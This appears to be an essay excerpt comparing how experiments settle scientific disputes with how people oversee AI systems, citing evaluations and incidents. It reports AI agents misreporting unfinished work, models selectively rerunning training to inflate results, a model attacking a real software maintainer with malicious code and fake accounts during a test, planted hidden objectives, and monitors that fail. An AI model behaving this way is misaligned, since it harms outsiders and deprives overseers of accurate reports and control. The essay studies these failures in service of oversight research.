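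Cold fusion gives each side some support. The groups in Georgia and Texas had strong reasons to want to be right, yet they withdrew their claims when they found faults in their equipment, which is hard to explain by interests alone. But after 1989 researchers avoided the subject partly because it was disreputable. According to Physics World, even some members of one leader's own research group didn't know about the Google project. The dispute ended for most scientists, but supporters continued to hold conferences and publish their own journal.

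Interests seem to matter more in some other fields. In a study of 452 eminent life scientists who died early, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders then published about 8% more in the dead scientists' fields. The outsiders may have had good ideas but little chance of being heard. Studies in which many teams analyse the same data give mixed evidence on whether bias affects results. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, published in 2022, describes how teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of their 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the idea, 23 supported it and 12 were that the data couldn't test it. The paper reports that researchers' expertise and prior attitudes didn't explain the differences. But when George Borjas and Nate Breznau re-analysed the project in 2024, they found that teams that favoured immigration tended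 to report more favourable effects.

Strevens's rule helps to explain why rivals keep running experiments, but following it doesn't guarantee agreement. The consciousness researchers followed it unusually strictly, putting their predictions, methods and criteria on record, and they are still divided. The dispute was less restrained outside the journals. In 2023, after the first results came out, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling IIT pseudoscience.

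On this evidence, experiments settle disputes most reliably in physics and chemistry, where researchers can often test an instrument separately, repeat the measurement more precisely and derive a definite number from each theory. Ecologists and social scientists study effects that vary from place to place, and they can defend a wider range of methods for analysing them. Consciousness researchers also have trouble connecting their theories to anything they can measure. Gibbons and colleagues note that critics complain nobody can currently calculate phi for something as complex as a human brain. Even with electrodes in every part of the cortex, an experimenter would be testing a guess about where phi is highest.

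## How much of science's advantage over AI oversight survives?

Consciousness researchers can check whether a participant named the right shape, but not whether the participant consciously saw it. People who oversee AI systems are often in a similar position. For some questions they can score a judgment against a ground truth, meaning a right answer known by some trusted route, but for others they have only judgments.

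Mathematics is the easiest case. If an AI system writes a proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can confirm that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Anyone can rerun the checker, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. People still have to check that the proved statement is the one they wanted. For example, a programmer who asks for a proof that a program's output is always in alphabetical order might get a program that always outputs an empty list. But reading one statement is much easier than following a long proof.

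Measured performance is nearly as firm. An overseer can run tests to check whether an AI system has fixed some software. The tests can be wrong too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) audited a popular coding benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. If correct solutions failed all of those tasks, a perfect system would score only about 70%. But people can find such faults by examining the tasks, without first deciding how good any AI system is.

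Overseers can check honesty in some cases. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 AI agents to review collections of files, then compared each agent's report with the record of which files it had opened. In two-thirds of runs, the agent had left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those it didn't tell the user. That makes

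2/3 × 4/5 ≈ 0.53,

or just over half of all runs. The record is a ground truth for what the agents did. It doesn't show whether an agent meant to mislead anyone or had lost track of its own work, because no log records an intention.

### Two studies of AI researchers

Two recent studies used different methods to test whether AI agents can do AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment in which two models were given 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and each was asked to invent a better way of training a language model. Their methods were compared with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Each model's score was the share of the human method's improvement that its own method achieved.

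GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared results after similar amounts of time and excluded gains that broke the rules. Claude Fable 5's method didn't help at all.

Both models implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded. Both had rerun almost identical training and benefited from the lucky results. In its working, Fable 5 described the reruns as done "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high. Levine had found a similar effect with random numbers. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

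Epoch's researchers could correct the claims because they had the scores and the records of how the models got them. They still had to make some judgments, such as whether to adjust for training time, and that choice accounts for much of the difference between 35% and 15%. But a reader who disagrees can see that choice and use the other figure.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that can't be reduced to a score. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus a separate allowance for experiments. An author of the original paper then reviewed the result. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had completed nearly all the engineering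 by themselves, but they gave up their most promising ideas after small, weak experiments.

The reviewers were well qualified, since they had spent months on the same questions. But they knew that an AI system had written the papers, might have preferred their own approach, and were co-authors of the study. Anonymous review might not have been better, since two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same submissions disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that others could examine them, and some of the papers' faults could be spotted without expertise. For example, both papers exceeded the page limit.

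The agents had also asked AI reviewers for feedback. One reviewer, a copy of the agent that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish how accurate the reviewer was. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

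*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. All three authors worked on the study of the NeurIPS papers, which they cite, so this isn't an independent finding. A single round with two papers also can't show that the gap is growing. Epoch's result gives their claim some separate support. Epoch's agents had to come up with their own ideas, and they did badly even with a measured score, so the problem isn't only that human reviewers are hard to please.

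Whether overseers can see how a system reached its result seems to matter more than whether the task was open-ended. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that an assessment of 135 AI-generated papers found integrity defects in 114 (84%). It says the findings highlight the limits of checking only the final manuscript. Epoch's researchers would have faced the same limits if they had read only the write-ups.

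### Can the results surprise the overseers?

AI oversight can meet the weakest standard for an arbiter, which is that a result could contradict what the experimenters expect. Before Kirgis and colleagues ran their experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents resolved all but one error.

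A more alarming surprise came in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could hack. The models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left them connected to the internet. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI said this behaviour was of "an extent and severity we did not anticipate", Cyber Daily reports.

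It is harder to know what to make of a test that finds nothing. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed cases. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the test was to catch sabotage. Suppose a model sabotages one task in 1,000, and overseers always recognise sabotage when they see it. The probability that they find none in 300 tasks is

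0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74.

If the model sabotaged one task in 100, the probability of a clean result in 300 tasks would be only about 0.05. A clean result is therefore good evidence against frequent sabotage, but it hardly tests the claim that the model never sabotages a task. Physicists have the same difficulty with rare events, but they usually know better what such an event would look like in their detector. An overseer might mistake a subtle act of sabotage for an ordinary bug.

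### Testing one assumption about Mythos 5

People were quick to see the attack as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model didn't reliably respect the limits set for it. This conclusion relies on the auxiliary assumption that the model had enough information to tell that its target was real. Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas" and said they were part of the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, better information might have prevented the attack.

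In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident. A model on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the responses so that nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

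With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs. So the prohibition made far more difference than evidence that someone would get hurt.

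This is much like what physicists did with OPERA's cables and clocks. The researchers changed one assumption, kept the rest of the situation the same, and found that a lack of information didn't explain the attacks. But they couldn't show how the model interpreted the information. The answers came from different runs from the attacks, so Mythos 5 might have treated the maintainer as real when questioned and as simulated when working.

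Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was engaging in a form of motivated reasoning. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants have these files too, so the file was about as likely with a human maintainer as with an AI one and should have left the odds unchanged. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the answers of the models they tested, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would not all favour the same conclusion, so this is good evidence of a bias. It is weaker evidence about the cause, which the researchers suspect is training that rewards models for completing tasks. They didn't have the information about Mythos 5's training needed to test this.

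AISI had made another mistake that might explain the attacks. Cyber Daily reports that the tasks had no apparent solution because AISI had configured them incorrectly, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios, but each one began with a summary of failed attempts. The results therefore show that the behaviour also occurs outside that exercise, but not how often it would occur on a task that was going well.

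| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
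| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score, but their reasoning suggests different explanations. If GPT-5.5 held back mainly because an attack looked too difficult, it might attack when one looked easy. This is contrastive underdetermination on a small scale, and overseers can reduce it by rerunning the scenarios without the obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues also couldn't tell whether newer Anthropic models attacked less because their training had improved or because they more often recognised the scenario as a test. Physicists studying neutrinos don't have this last problem, because neutrinos can't recognise a test.

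### Planted faults and natural ones

Weber's critics calibrated their detectors with surrogate signals. Overseers can do something similar by giving a model a known fault and asking auditors to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. Developers often train a model using a second system that scores its answers, and that system makes mistakes. The researchers taught their model about some of these mistakes and then trained it to exploit them, until it did whatever it believed would get a high score. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this, and three discovered the objective. The fourth was the only team without access to the model's inner workings and training data.

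The researchers knew the right answer, so they could score the auditors, much as LIGO could when it opened the envelope. They also learned which kinds of access helped. But the planted objective may have been unusually easy to find, because a team searching the training data could come across documents describing the scoring system's mistakes. If a model picked up a bad objective by accident, nobody would have written documents about it.

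Weber's critics could defend using sound pulses in place of gravitational waves because they had a theory of how a bar responds to both. Overseers have no comparable theory of how goals form in a model, so they would have to compare planted faults with natural ones, which requires natural cases they can label correctly.

Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that researchers lack the examples they need to test deception detectors, which are statements they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve, not only on whether the statement is false. A model told to play a dishonest character might give a false answer to deceive the user or just to play the part. Mythos 5's false claim that the maintainer was simulated is hard to label even after a long investigation, because it could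 have been a lie, a mistake or something in between.

Natural cases are easier to use when the question is about conduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of everything a model wrote and did) and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The new search found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

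The known incidents provide a rough calibration. If the new search could detect only half of all incidents, it would have had a

0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06

chance of finding all four. If it could detect 80% of them, the chance would be about 0.41. So the result makes a very poor search unlikely, but the search could still be missing one incident in five. Even this assumes that the four cases were independent of one another and typical of the rest. They all came from tests built by the same outside partner, and in each one Claude had instructions saying that it had no internet access when it did. An incident that began in a different way might be harder to find.

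### How independent are the methods?

Overseers can study a model by watching what it does, reading its reasoning, questioning it, examining its internal network or checking its claims against other records. They used the first three methods on Mythos 5, and one of their most useful findings was that its answers did not match its actions. Someone who had only questioned the model would have thought it understood the limits of the exercise and respected them.

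But the reasoning and the answers both come from the model under investigation. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how to verify them, although the researchers couldn't have understood the incident without them. They also report that in an earlier Anthropic incident involving Mythos 5, the company's automatic monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A monitor that relies on a model's explanation can make the same mistake as the model, and adding more monitors of the same kind wouldn't help much.

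Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of the July incident, which gives some protection against one group's errors or interests. But they worked from the same transcripts and discussed their findings along the way. AISI also used a single Anthropic model, Opus 5, to run all 100 of its later scenarios, so any blind spot in Opus 5 could have affected the results for all eight models.

Examining the network doesn't depend on what the model writes, but it can still support more than one explanation. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to list every candidate explanation of how a network computed simple logical functions. They found that different parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that several different algorithms could fit the same network equally well.

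Nobody can make such a list for a large language model, so it isn't clear how far the finding extends. The finding also may not matter for every purpose. Two explanations of a network might differ on which parts produce its behaviour but both predict that it will refuse to attack a stranger. Rival explanations are a problem for overseers when they predict different behaviour in untested situations, and a new test could then help to decide between them.

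Independent checks are easier to find where good benchmarks exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and excessive flattery. The agents could test their methods on public benchmarks and improve them. The researchers then tried the best methods on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements carried over, and they were larger than those achieved by 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

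A method that only exploited quirks in one benchmark would probably have failed some of these checks. But the checks could all rest on the same wrong idea of what deception is, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda's point about labels applies to benchmarks as well as detectors. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to faults that researchers already know how to measure. They cite a warning that automated research could be dangerous on hard-to-supervise tasks, where people with flawed judgment may let errors through.

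### Could oversight improve as thermometry did?

The makers of early thermometers had no ground truth either, but they made progress by epistemic iteration, using each imperfect standard to build a better one. If AI oversight can improve in the same way, science's advantage is only a matter of degree and should shrink.

Some parts of oversight have improved very quickly. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well AI systems find known kinds of error in studies of government policy. The best systems found about 30% of the errors in early 2025, about five in six by February 2026, and 99% by July 2026. The 99% figure is for papers with one error each. It also doesn't count false alarms, and a system that objected to every sentence would find every error. The researchers measured false alarms separately, using an older system. Still, a checker this good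 could help find mistakes in the next benchmark, including ones its builders missed.

Overseers can also replace a question they can't answer with one they can. NolanSmyth and colleagues couldn't observe whether an agent was being honest, but they could see which files it had opened. Scientists do something somewhat similar when they read the height of a column of mercury instead of observing temperature directly. AI oversight also compares more favourably with ecology or consciousness research than with physics. Ecologists who analysed the same data reached opposite conclusions and had no known correct answer to check them against.

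Another advantage of thermometry is that its methods all tracked a single quantity, whereas honesty in an AI system may not be a single quantity. Mythos 5 gave the right answer when asked about the attack and then carried out the attack while working, and it isn't obvious that either behaviour shows what the model "really" thought. If there is no single quantity to measure, better measurements of the model's answers and actions won't converge.

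The models being measured also keep changing. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of AISI's scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. Epoch's researchers found that even a fixed test can stop measuring the same thing. While they were finishing their study, companies released new models that had probably learned about the human invention during training, so these models could score better without inventing anything. Water, by contrast, boiled in much the same way for De Luc in the 1770s as for Chang more than two centuries later.

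A single model is more stable than this suggests. Developers can store an exact copy, and researchers can restart it repeatedly from the same point, changing one line of a summary each time. Physicists can't rerun a merger of two black holes this way. So overseers have stable phenomena to study, at least within one model, and experiments like AISI's can establish quite precise facts about them.

Those facts are hard to carry over to the next model. This may not matter much for questions about what a system did, because a log of opened files or a proof checker works the same way for any model. The case for a difference in kind between science and AI oversight is much stronger for questions about what a system intends. An auditor who learns to recognise a planted goal in one model has some reason to expect the same signs in its successor, but can't confirm this without another case where the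 answer is known. Overseers therefore have to repeat much of the calibration for each new model, and they may have only a few months before it is replaced.
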